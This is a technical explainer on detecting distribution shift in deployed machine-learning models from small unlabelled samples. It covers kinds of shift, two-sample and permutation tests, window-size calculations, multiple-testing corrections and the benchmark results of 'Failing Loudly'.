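# Detecting distribution shift between training and deployment data from small samples

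## The question a shift detector answers

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives once it is in use. A shift detector is a statistical procedure that takes a batch of new inputs, usually without labels, and tests whether they come from the same distribution as the training data. Detectors are useful because a model's measured accuracy holds only for data like the data it was measured on, and in most deployments nobody has the labels to measure it again.

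In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell whether the centre of a small image patch from a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The training set had 302,436 patches from ten slides at each of three Dutch hospitals. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the same slides, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had picked the fifth hospital because its patches looked most distinctive. To check whether its tissue was just harder to classify, they moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which points to unfamiliarity more than difficulty. Differences in staining, the dyeing of tissue before it goes under the microscope, seem to be the main cause.

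Koh and colleagues could see the drop because they had labels for every hospital, but a hospital that installs such a classifier has only the patches. The training data come from a source distribution, P, and the deployment data from a target distribution, Q. The detector uses a reference set, held-out data from P, and a window, the batch of n deployment inputs on which it makes one decision. Here the first three hospitals supply P and the fifth supplies Q, and a window might be the first 20 patches scanned on the day the software goes live. The reference data must be held out because a network is typically more confident on its own training examples than on fresh ones from the same source, and that gap alone could look like a shift.

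### Which shifts unlabelled data can reveal

An input x and its label y occur together with probability p(x, y) at the source and q(x, y) at the target. The joint probability can be factored as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y), and each of the commonly named shifts assumes that one of these factors is the same at the source and the target.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Staining fits this description because the new hospital's patches are a different pink, but the colour doesn't affect whether a patch shows tumour. In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change while p(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier, trained in August, that calls about 0.1% of chest X-rays positive for several months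 and then 5% in January. More people have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes it as occurring in fields whose classes depend on some frame of reference. If pathologists agreed on a stricter criterion for tumour tissue, the same patch could be labelled differently from one year to the next.

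Unlabelled inputs give evidence only about p(x) and q(x). Covariate shift is by definition a change in p(x), so a detector can find it given a large enough window. Label shift usually changes p(x) too, because p(x) is an average of the class distributions p(x | y) weighted by the class proportions, and changing the weights generally changes the average. Lipton and colleagues proved that, under label shift, the true class proportions change if and only if the predicted proportions do, provided that the training data contain every class that occurs in the deployment data and that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class) is invertible.

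Concept shift with unchanged inputs leaves no trace. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs an example with two features that follow the same normal distribution before and after, while their relation to the label changes. Anything computed from the inputs alone, the model's outputs included, then has the same distribution on both sides, and no amount of data helps. (Concept shift can also bring a change in p(x) with it, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. A detector may then raise an alarm, but on account of the inputs.)

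Papers disagree about whether label shift can be identified without labels. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, write that covariate shift is the only kind that can. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that a detector can target label shift as well, given an assumption about what stays fixed. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "identify" means. If a pneumonia classifier's positive predictions on X-rays jump from 0.1% to 5%, then p(x) has changed. The cause could be an outbreak, or a new X-ray machine whose images the classifier misreads, and the unlabelled images may not show which. Someone who knows that there is an outbreak and no new machine can assume label shift. So a detector can find a change in the inputs without assuming a kind of shift, but identifying the kind requires an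 assumption. The kind matters for estimating the true rate of pneumonia. In an outbreak the rate may well be above 5%, since a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. If the classifier is misreading images from a new machine, the rate could still be 0.1%.

The classification also becomes unclear when Q produces inputs that P never does. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that concept shift is then ill-defined, because the source has no p(y | x) for such inputs and so there is nothing to compare the target's p(y | x) with. This could happen at a hospital whose dye produces colours absent from every training slide.

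### A window or a single input

Much of the work on unfamiliar data concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether one particular input is an outlier. An out-of-distribution detector flags an input that would be very improbable under P, whereas a shift detector evaluates the window as a whole. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that shift detection reduces to anomaly detection when the window contains only one input. With more inputs, the two questions can have different answers.

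Suppose one of the three original hospitals starts to scan only slides that a doctor has already marked as suspicious. The stain and scanner are unchanged, but nine in ten patches now contain tumour, compared with five in ten in the training data. Every patch resembles thousands in the reference set, so an outlier detector has nothing to flag, even though Q differs greatly from P. Koh and colleagues use the term subpopulation shift for the same pattern in groups such as world regions or demographic identities, where training covered all the groups but their proportions have changed.

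Something similar happened to the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share. The example is imperfect because COVID-19 patients were also new to the model, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate.

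Scores for single inputs can still be combined to decide whether a window has shifted. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) scored the model's uncertainty on every input and compared the window's average score with the source sample's. They report that this approach can miss changes in the population. Pooling nonetheless has a clear advantage over judging inputs one by one, because weak evidence from each input adds up. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested both approaches on a classifier of aerial photographs whose accuracy fell from 98.21% on its own collection to 84.37% on another. Six single-input detectors reached an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. (AUROC is the probability that a random shifted image gets a more unusual score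 than a random source image, so 0.5 is chance.) Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally did better as the window grew, and one of them, the Cramér–von Mises test, detected the shift at high rates with only 16. Those rates count only shifted windows, so a test that raises alarms too readily would also score well.

### Hypotheses and errors

A shift detector of this kind is a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that there is no shift, p(x) = q(x), and the alternative is that p(x) ≠ q(x). The test reduces the two samples to a single number, the test statistic. The user can derive or simulate the distribution of this statistic when there is no shift.

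Suppose the tumour classifier calls half of the reference patches positive, and the test statistic is the number of patches it calls positive in a window of 20. Without a shift, the expected count is 10. Suppose the observed count is 15. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here that means a count of 15 or more, or 5 or fewer, which has a probability of 4.1% under the binomial distribution. The p-value is not the probability that no shift has happened, which also depends on how common shifts are. The user chooses a significance level beforehand, often 5%, and the test reports a shift when the p-value is at or below that level.

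The significance level is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test reports a shift when there is none. Power is the probability that it reports a shift when there is one, and it depends on the shift. If nine patches in ten were positive under Q, the rule above would detect the shift in 99% of windows, but if seven in ten were, it would do so in only 42%. If a detector with a small window reports no shift, that is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has changed. A model can also be unreliable when there is no shift. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes this in deployments whose distribution matches the training distribution but has a long tail of rare situations that the training set barely covers. Conversely, an alarm does not establish that accuracy has dropped.

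The binomial calculation works because the distribution of a count has a known formula. For most statistics on images or text, no known formula holds at small n, but a permutation test can replace it. The test pools the reference set and the window, randomly picks 20 points as the new window, treats the rest as the reference set, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this, say, 999 times. If P and Q are the same, the real window is one more random choice of 20 points, so its statistic is equally likely to land at any rank among the 1,000 values. If 19 of the 999 recomputed values match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

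The argument requires the points to be exchangeable, which may not hold when several come from the same slide. Twenty patches from one slide resemble each other more than twenty patches drawn from thirty slides do, so a permutation test could detect a shift that reflects only one patient's tissue.

### Abstention and coverage

Some detectors build on a selective classifier, a model that may decline to answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues define it as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is 1 if the model answers on input x and 0 if it abstains. In practice g usually comes from a confidence score κ(x) and a threshold θ, with g(x) = 1 whenever κ(x) ≥ θ. A common confidence score is the largest entry in the network's softmax output, which is the probability it assigns to its top class.

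Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain, c(θ, P) = E_P[g(x)], and empirical coverage is the same share in a finite sample. Suppose that at θ = 0.9 the tumour classifier answers on 80% of the reference patches but on only 11 of the 20 in the window, so empirical coverage falls from 80% to 55%. Measuring this drop requires no labels, though measuring the accuracy of its answers would. Coverage turns a score for single inputs into a statistic for a window, but it can detect only shifts that move confidence scores across the threshold.

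### Plentiful reference data, few new points

The two samples are rarely similar in size. Rabanser and colleagues held out 10,000 source images and varied the number of new ones from 10 to 10,000. Ginsberg and colleagues aim to detect shift in windows of as few as ten observations. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths on the medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. They fitted their detector on 10,000 patients and ran it over a rolling 14-day window.

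Small windows are partly a choice, because the model runs unchecked while a larger window fills. They can also reveal a shift that a larger window hides. Subasri and colleagues found no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a rolling window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. Small windows also give noisier results. With thousands of reference points and a few dozen new ones, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the window, and more reference data hardly reduce it. More reference data can, however, slow each decision if the test compares every new window with the entire reference set, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues looked for a detector whose running time per window does not grow with the size of that set.

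### What the user has to decide

Whoever sets up a detector must first choose whether to compare the raw inputs, a network's internal features, its class probabilities, or just its confidence. A compact representation reduces the noise in comparisons based on a small sample, but it can also erase the shift, because different inputs may map to the same output. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but speculate that it is very unlikely unless an adversary arranges it.

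The choice of statistic is partly independent of the representation. The statistic may be a distance between two distributions of outputs, a kernel-based distance, the accuracy of a second classifier trained to tell the samples apart, coverage, or the rate at which the outputs of specially trained copies of the model differ from the model's own. Each statistic needs a threshold, which can come from a formula, permutations, or a bound computed on source data. A sensible false-alarm rate depends on how much a false alarm burdens the people who have to respond.

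It helps to decide how to respond to an alarm before the first one occurs. The University of Michigan used no formal test when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Subasri and colleagues updated their model on newer data when they detected a shift, and report that this improved its predictions during the pandemic. As an easier first step, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the new inputs that look least like the source data and checking the model's answers on those.

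## How many samples are needed, and how to set the false-alarm rate

Many detectors reduce each input to a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and compare the window's scores with the reference set's. The window size needed to detect a shift depends mainly on how far the shift moves the score. Suppose the reference set is so large that the score's mean and standard deviation under P can be treated as known, and that under Q the mean moves by d standard deviations while the spread stays the same. The average of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so the shift moves the average of a window of n scores by d√n standard errors.

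A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors in 5% of cases. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore reports a shift when the window's average lies more than 1.645 standard errors from the source mean in the expected direction. For 80% power, the shifted average must centre 0.842 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a normal variable falls more than 0.842 below its mean in only 20% of cases. Setting d√n = 1.645 + 0.842 gives

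n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² = 6.18 / d².

If the tumour classifier's confidence averages 0.90 on source patches with a standard deviation of 0.10, a drop to 0.80 (d = 1) takes about 7 patches to detect, a drop to 0.85 (d = 0.5) takes 25, and a drop to 0.88 (d = 0.2) takes 155. The figure of 7 is approximate because confidence scores are usually skewed, so an average of seven is not quite normally distributed. A window of 10 patches gives 80% power only against shifts of at least 0.79 standard deviations, and a window of 100 only against shifts of at least 0.25.

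When the scores are normal, no other test of the same score has more power against this shift, so a detector can use a smaller window only if it finds a score that the shift moves further. In practice, most users need a somewhat larger window. A user who doesn't know whether confidence will rise or fall needs a two-sided test, which raises the constant from 6.18 to 7.85 and the window at d = 0.5 from 25 to 32. A finite reference set of m points adds its own error, so 1/n + 1/m replaces 1/n. With 1,000 reference points, the window grows only from 25 patches to 26, but Ginsberg and colleagues had only 120 reference points for some of their tests on heart-disease records. With 120, a window of 50 is about as informative as a window of 35 with unlimited reference points.

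A stricter false-alarm rate requires more data. At d = 0.5, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% raises the one-sided requirement from 25 inputs to 41. The extra inputs can be worthwhile if shifts are rare. For example, if one window in 50 contains a shift and the test has 80% power, only about a quarter of alarms are real at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with about 62% at 1%. More frequent testing also produces more false alarms, and one test a day at 5% produces about 18 a year.

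### When only part of the window shifts

The formula assumes that every input shifts. If only a tenth of them do, each by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.1 standard deviations and n rises from 7 to about 620. About 62 of those 620 inputs have shifted, nine times as many as before, because the unshifted inputs add noise. Rabanser and colleagues ran their detectors with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images altered. If the alteration moves an image's score by one standard deviation, the formula gives windows of about 620, 25 and 7 images for those fractions.

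When only some of the inputs shift, a test that gives more weight to extreme scores works better than one based on the average. Here it would need fewer than 620 inputs, though still several hundred. The advantage is larger when the affected inputs move a long way. If a tenth of all inputs move by five standard deviations, a test based on the average of a window of 20 has about 63% power, while one based on the largest score in the window has about 88%.

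### Testing several scores at once

A classifier with ten classes produces ten probabilities, and a shift may move only one of them. If we tested each at the 5% level and the ten scores were independent, we would get at least one false alarm in about 40% of unshifted windows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests, K, and reports a shift if the smallest p-value is below α/K. Each test then has a false-alarm probability of α/K, and the probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of these K probabilities, which is α.

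With ten scores, each test must have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to 2.576. If one score shifts by 0.5 standard deviations, the required window is (2.576 + 0.842)² / 0.25, or about 47 samples, compared with 25 if it were known in advance which score to watch. Each additional score increases the required window by less than the one before, as the table shows.

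| Shift in one score (standard deviations) | 1 score | 10 scores | 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 47 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 155 | 292 | 427 |

*Inputs needed for 80% power with one-sided tests, a 5% overall false-alarm rate and a large reference set.*

If all ten scores moved by 0.5 independently, any of the ten tests could catch the shift and 10 inputs would be enough. So adding scores helps if the shift is likely to affect many of them, but otherwise mostly adds noise.

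The Bonferroni correction keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target however the scores depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it. But it is too strict when the scores are positively correlated. If all ten scores were identical, the real false-alarm rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%. A permutation test on the smallest p-value avoids this by shuffling whole inputs. Each input's ten scores stay together, so the shuffled windows preserve the dependence between scores.

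### What permutation tests can and cannot resolve

The thresholds so far come from the normal distribution, which may fit more complicated statistics poorly. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, simulated a statistic that compares category counts in two samples of 100 from the same distribution. The shape of the statistic's distribution was very different with 5, 100 and 10,000 categories, so a threshold that was right for one case would be wrong for another. Large-sample formulas also tend to assume that both samples grow in proportion, as Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) do by default in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, a review of 118 methods. That assumption doesn't fit a window of 20 points compared with 10,000 reference points.

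A permutation test avoids these problems when the points are exchangeable, but the number of ways to divide the pooled points limits how small its p-value can be. With two samples of 3, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six points form the window. Many statistics, such as the absolute difference between two averages, keep the same value when the two samples are swapped, so each division ties with its swapped version. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/20, or 10%, and a test at the 5% level can never report a shift, however large. With two samples of 4, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

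A large reference set removes the floor on the p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that divisions have mirror images only when the two samples are the same size. A window of 3 and a reference set of 1,000 can be divided in about 168 million ways. This count assumes that all the scores differ, but hard class predictions contain many ties. If the classifier labels half of the reference patches positive, a window of 3 has a 12.5% chance of being all positive without any shift, and more reference data won't lower that chance. The power calculation also still applies, so a window of 3 can reveal only a very large shift.

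There are too many divisions to enumerate (168 million), so the usual test draws B of them at random. If b of these give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where the added 1 counts the real arrangement. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which this formula is exact. Phipson and Smyth found that much published software reports b/B instead. With 100 permutations and a 5% level, using b/B gives a real false-alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%.

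That error is harmless in a single test but serious when a correction for many tests follows. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher uses 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero and pass any correction. With the right formula, too few permutations can make it impossible for any test to pass the correction. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses 100 permutations to test a single distance computed over all dimensions, which is enough at the 5% level. But with ten separate tests and a Bonferroni correction, 100 permutations each would never detect a shift, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.99%, and each test has to reach 0.5%. Ten tests need at least 199 permutations each.

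### Calibrating on windows of source data

Another way to set the threshold is to run the whole detector on data that have not shifted. Ginsberg and colleagues draw 100 windows from held-out source data, each the size of the deployment window, compute the statistic on each, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. This can be done before deployment, and it works for statistics that involve training a model, as long as the calibration runs use the same settings as the real one. The window sizes must match because averages over smaller windows vary more, so a threshold set on windows of 100 samples would cause far too many false alarms on windows of 10.

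A threshold set from 100 windows is imprecise because only about five of the values lie beyond it. If the detector reports a shift whenever the statistic exceeds the 95th of the 100 ordered values, its false-alarm rate is 5.9% on average, for the same reason as with b/B. But the user calibrates once and keeps that threshold, so the actual rate may differ from the average. For a continuous statistic, standard results on ordered samples imply that the rate lies between 2.6% and 10.2% in nine calibrations out of ten. Using the 96th value lowers the average to 5.0%, but the range is still about 2% to 9%. With 1,000 windows, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

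These ranges assume independent windows. If the held-out set has only 120 records, two random windows of 50 share about 21 records, and the threshold is less certain than these ranges indicate. Ties are also a problem when a statistic has few possible values. In a window of 10, the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree can take only 11 values, so several calibration windows may tie at the threshold. Reporting a shift only for values strictly above the threshold can then push the false-alarm rate well below 5%, which reduces power.

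Calibration windows can also preserve dependence between inputs, which random permutations destroy. If each deployment window will hold 20 patches from one slide, each calibration window should too. The threshold then allows for ordinary differences between slides. Setting it this way needs many source slides, however, and the three original hospitals in the tumour example supplied only 30 in total.

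### The cost of splitting a small window

Some detectors have to learn what distinguishes the window from the source data. A model can fit chance patterns in its training points, so the textbook approach is to train on one half of the window and test on the other. For example, Rabanser and colleagues used a domain classifier, which predicts which sample a point came from. They trained it on half of each sample and tested whether its accuracy on the rest was better than chance.

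Halving the source data barely reduces power when there are thousands of points, but halving the window reduces it substantially. If a score moves by 0.5 standard deviations, a window of 20 gives 72% power, while the 10 inputs left after a split give 47%. Reaching 80% power takes a window of 25 without a split and 50 with one, even if the training half reveals the best possible score.

A detector that estimates the direction of a shift from only a few inputs usually estimates it poorly. Suppose each input has ten independent features, the shift moves their joint mean by one standard deviation in an unknown direction, and the detector estimates that direction from the average of ten inputs. The estimate's typical error is as large as the shift itself, so the shift moves the detector's score by only about 0.7 standard deviations. Reaching 80% power then takes about 13 more inputs, set aside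 for testing, compared with 7 if the detector used the correct direction.

Ginsberg and colleagues proved a result for a split window, then abandoned the split for this reason. Their detector trains on the whole window and computes its statistic on the same inputs. This inflates the statistic, but the comparison remains fair because the calibration runs train on source windows in the same way, which inflates their statistics too. The method needs less data but more computing time, since the user has to repeat the training for each of the 100 calibration windows.

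### Minimax limits and the effect of dimension

The calculations above assume a known kind of shift. Minimax theory describes how well the best possible test performs against the hardest-to-detect shift of a given size, when the shift could be anywhere in the input space. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) illustrates why dimension matters, using inputs spread evenly over a D-dimensional cube and an inner cube that covers the middle half of each axis. In ten dimensions, the inner cube holds 1/1,024 of the volume, so a window of 100 inputs misses it entirely 91% of the time, and no test can detect a change confined to a region from which it has no data.

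Their theorem extends work that Yuri Ingster published in 1987 on one-dimensional data and a known source distribution. It measures the size of a shift, ε, by the L² distance between the two densities, the square root of their integrated squared difference. The densities must be smooth to order s, where s = 1 means roughly that they have bounded slopes. For samples of sizes m and n, there is a constant c such that if

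ε ≤ c · min(m, n)^(−2s/(4s + D)),

then every test has a worst-case false-alarm rate and a worst-case miss rate that add up to at least one half. A test with 5% false alarms and 80% power has a sum of one quarter, so it is out of reach for shifts that small.

The bound implies that the sample size n must grow at least like (1/ε)^(2 + D/(2s)). With s = 1, halving ε multiplies this minimum by 5.7 in one dimension and by 128 in ten. By comparison, halving a mean shift in a known score quadruples the required window. Because the theorem leaves the constant c unspecified, it gives only a growth rate and can't replace the formula 6.18/d² for planning a particular window.

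The smaller of the two samples limits how small a shift a test can detect. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove this by considering an infinite reference set, which would reveal P exactly but leave Q uncertain. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) also uses the smaller sample size, for shifts measured by the integrated absolute difference between densities. Privacy protection can increase the number of samples needed. *Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy* (2024) finds that under strong local privacy, which randomises each record before collection, the smallest detectable shift shrinks more slowly as the samples grow, especially in higher dimensions.

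A simple test, the chi-squared test of Arias-Castro and colleagues, achieves the best rate. It divides each axis into κ equal intervals, counts each sample's points in every cell, and adds up the squared differences between the counts. The theory sets κ to n^(2/(4s + D)), rounded down. For 100 inputs and s = 1, this gives six intervals in one dimension. In ten dimensions it gives only one interval per axis, so all the data fall into a single cell and there is nothing to compare. At 128 inputs, there are two intervals per axis and 1,024 cells. These numbers are not exact, since the theory fixes κ only up to a constant, but they show how little a small window can detect in ten dimensions without further assumptions.

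Other statistics can need much larger samples than the chi-squared test. *Density estimation using the perceptron* (2023) analyses a test built on perceptrons, which divide the space with a flat boundary. For s = 1 and ten dimensions, the sample needed by its simplest version grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^13, compared with (1/ε)^7 for the chi-squared test. Kernel tests can also lose power in high dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by permutation because their theoretical threshold is unreliable in practice. Kim and colleagues later proved that permutation tests reach the same minimax rate, including with samples of unequal size, so using permutation does not make the required sample grow faster.

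Detectors still find shifts in images with thousands of pixels, partly because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if P and Q both lie on the same lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface replaces D in the bound. They leave open the case where Q lies on a different surface, as it might if a new hospital used an unfamiliar dye.

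The other reason is that many shifts are not the worst case. Several earlier papers claimed that their tests needed a sample size that grows only as (1/ε)², whatever the dimension. Arias-Castro and colleagues object that such results assume a shift in one fixed direction, an assumption they find hard to justify when neither distribution is known. The objection seems right for a general-purpose test, but someone monitoring a tumour classifier has a reason to prefer directions that change the classifier's outputs. Testing only the outputs makes the 6.18/d² calculation apply again, with its small windows, but misses shifts that leave the outputs unchanged.

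## Testing the outputs of the deployed model

A photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers, but a classifier for its ten classes turns each photograph into ten probabilities. The user can therefore reduce every input in the reference set and the window to a few numbers, then run a two-sample test on those numbers. If P and Q are the same, any fixed function of the inputs has the same distribution under both, so a badly chosen reduction lowers power but doesn't cause false alarms.

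The dimensionality reduction can be a general method such as principal components analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most. It can also be an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. Black-box shift detection (BBSD), which Lipton and colleagues introduced, uses the deployed classifier instead. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it requires no second model to be trained and works with old models whose internals nobody can inspect.

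### Why outputs are enough under label shift

Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts. Under label shift, the inputs within each true class y have the same distribution at the source and the target. Since the classifier computes ŷ from the input alone, the probability of each prediction given the true class also stays the same. Adding up over the true classes gives

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y).

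The predicted proportions are therefore the true proportions multiplied by the classifier's confusion matrix, whose entries here are p(ŷ | y). If the matrix is invertible, different true proportions always produce different predicted proportions, so comparing predictions is enough to detect a change in the true proportions.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of tumour patches and 10% of healthy patches positive. If a share r of patches contains tumour, it labels 0.1 + 0.8r of all patches positive. A rise in r from 50% to 70% raises the positive share from 50% to 66%, and a one-sided test with 80% power needs about 60 patches to detect this. If the classifier instead labels 70% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy patches positive, the positive share rises only from 50% to 58%, and the test needs about 240 patches. If the two rates are equal, the classifier's confusion matrix isn't invertible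 and the positive share doesn't change with r, so the test can't detect the shift with any number of patches.

A less extreme failure occurs when a class is so rare in the training data that the classifier never ranks it first, so its hard predictions never include that class. Lipton and colleagues point out that the class probabilities may still work if the classifier gives the rare class a higher probability, on average, for members of that class than for other examples.

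They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing a share of the fives from the source data. When half the fives were missing, a test on the outputs of a small network had more power than a kernel test on the images, and nearly as much as an ideal test that compared the true labels. Training the network further also increased power, which is consistent with the tumour calculation.

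Interpreting an alarm from the test doesn't require assuming label shift, because a difference in the output distributions always implies a difference in the input distributions. The assumptions are needed only to infer from unchanged outputs that the class proportions are also unchanged.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For continuous outputs such as probabilities, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Let F_P(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_Q(z) the same share in the window. The KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

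D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

Suppose the classifier's confidence on ten reference patches is 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, and on a window of five patches it is 0.55, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83 and 0.92. At z = 0.83, four of the five window values lie at or below z, but only three of the ten reference values do. The gap is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and no other z gives a larger one, so D = 0.5. There are 3,003 ways to choose which five of the fifteen values form the window, and 1,053 of them give a gap of at least 0.5. The p-value is therefore 35%, so the drop in confidence is weak evidence of a shift. With samples this small, D would have to reach 0.8 for a shift to be significant at the 5% level.

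The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test can detect any change in the distribution of a score. If a classifier becomes more confident on half the inputs and less confident on the other half, the average may stay the same, but the KS statistic changes. When only the average changes, however, the KS test needs more data to detect the shift than a test of the average does.

Rabanser and colleagues ran one KS test on each class probability and combined them with a Bonferroni correction. With ten classes and a large reference set, one of the gaps must then reach about 0.52 in a window of 10, 0.24 in a window of 50 and 0.17 in a window of 100. A normally distributed score that moves by one standard deviation has a true gap of 0.38. A window of 10 would usually miss it, and a window of 50 would almost always detect it. (For a classifier with two classes, one test is enough. The two probabilities add up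 to one, so their KS statistics are identical, and correcting for two tests wastes power.)

### The chi-squared test for hard labels

Some deployed models return only a class label. The user can then count how often each class occurs in the two samples and apply Pearson's chi-squared test, with the statistic

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The sum runs over every combination of sample and class. O is the observed count, and E is the count expected if both samples had the same class proportions. When there is no shift and the counts are large, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes.

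Suppose a classifier labels 5,000 of 10,000 reference patches positive, and 15 of the 20 patches in the deployment window. Pooling the samples gives expected window counts of about 10 positive and 10 negative. Each window count adds about 5²/10 = 2.5 to the chi-squared statistic and the reference counts add almost nothing, for a total of 4.99. With one degree of freedom, the chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 2.5%, but the exact binomial calculation gives 4.1%. The approximation therefore overstates the evidence for a shift even when the expected counts are 10. With ten equally common classes and a window of 10 patches, each expected count would be only 1, and a permutation test would be safer.

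### What "Failing Loudly" found

Rabanser and colleagues' experiments made BBSD a standard baseline. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the label classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network even then. The researchers set a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% for every test and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

They simulated ten shifts. Three added random noise to the pixels at increasing strength, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images by increasing amounts. One made adversarial changes, which are small alterations to the pixels computed to mislead a classifier. Another removed images of one class. The last two both rotated, moved and enlarged the images by the medium amount, but one also removed images of one class, while the other used a window that contained only that class. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.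 The table gives the share of shifts that the main methods detected, averaged over these settings.

| Representation and test | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 19% | 28% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 18% | 23% | 31% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Principal components, KS | 11% | 15% | 30% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 15% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
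| Hard labels, chi-squared | 3% | 7% | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 3% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 27% | 40% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 16% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% | – |

*Shifts detected at each window size. Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD, a kernel-based distance, on 10,000 images.*

KS tests on class probabilities performed best overall, but with 10 or 20 images they only matched MMD on an untrained autoencoder, and every method detected less than a third of the shifts at those sizes. Hard labels did much worse than probabilities because a network can become much less confident before its top class changes. The domain classifier needed half of each window for training, which left only half for the test.

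With the same probabilities, MMD detected 25% of shifts at 50 images, compared with 47% for the KS test. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it registers a fall in confidence from 0.9999 to 0.99. MMD uses the distance between probability vectors, which that fall barely changes. This probably explains part of the difference.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the size of the shift and the share of images affected. KS tests on the probabilities detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images and 82% with 100. For medium shifts, the rates were 21% and 38%, and for small ones 0% and 14%. Even with 10,000 images, the tests detected only 54% of small shifts. With 100 images, they detected 25% of shifts that changed a tenth of the images, 53% of those that changed half and 64% of those that changed all of them.

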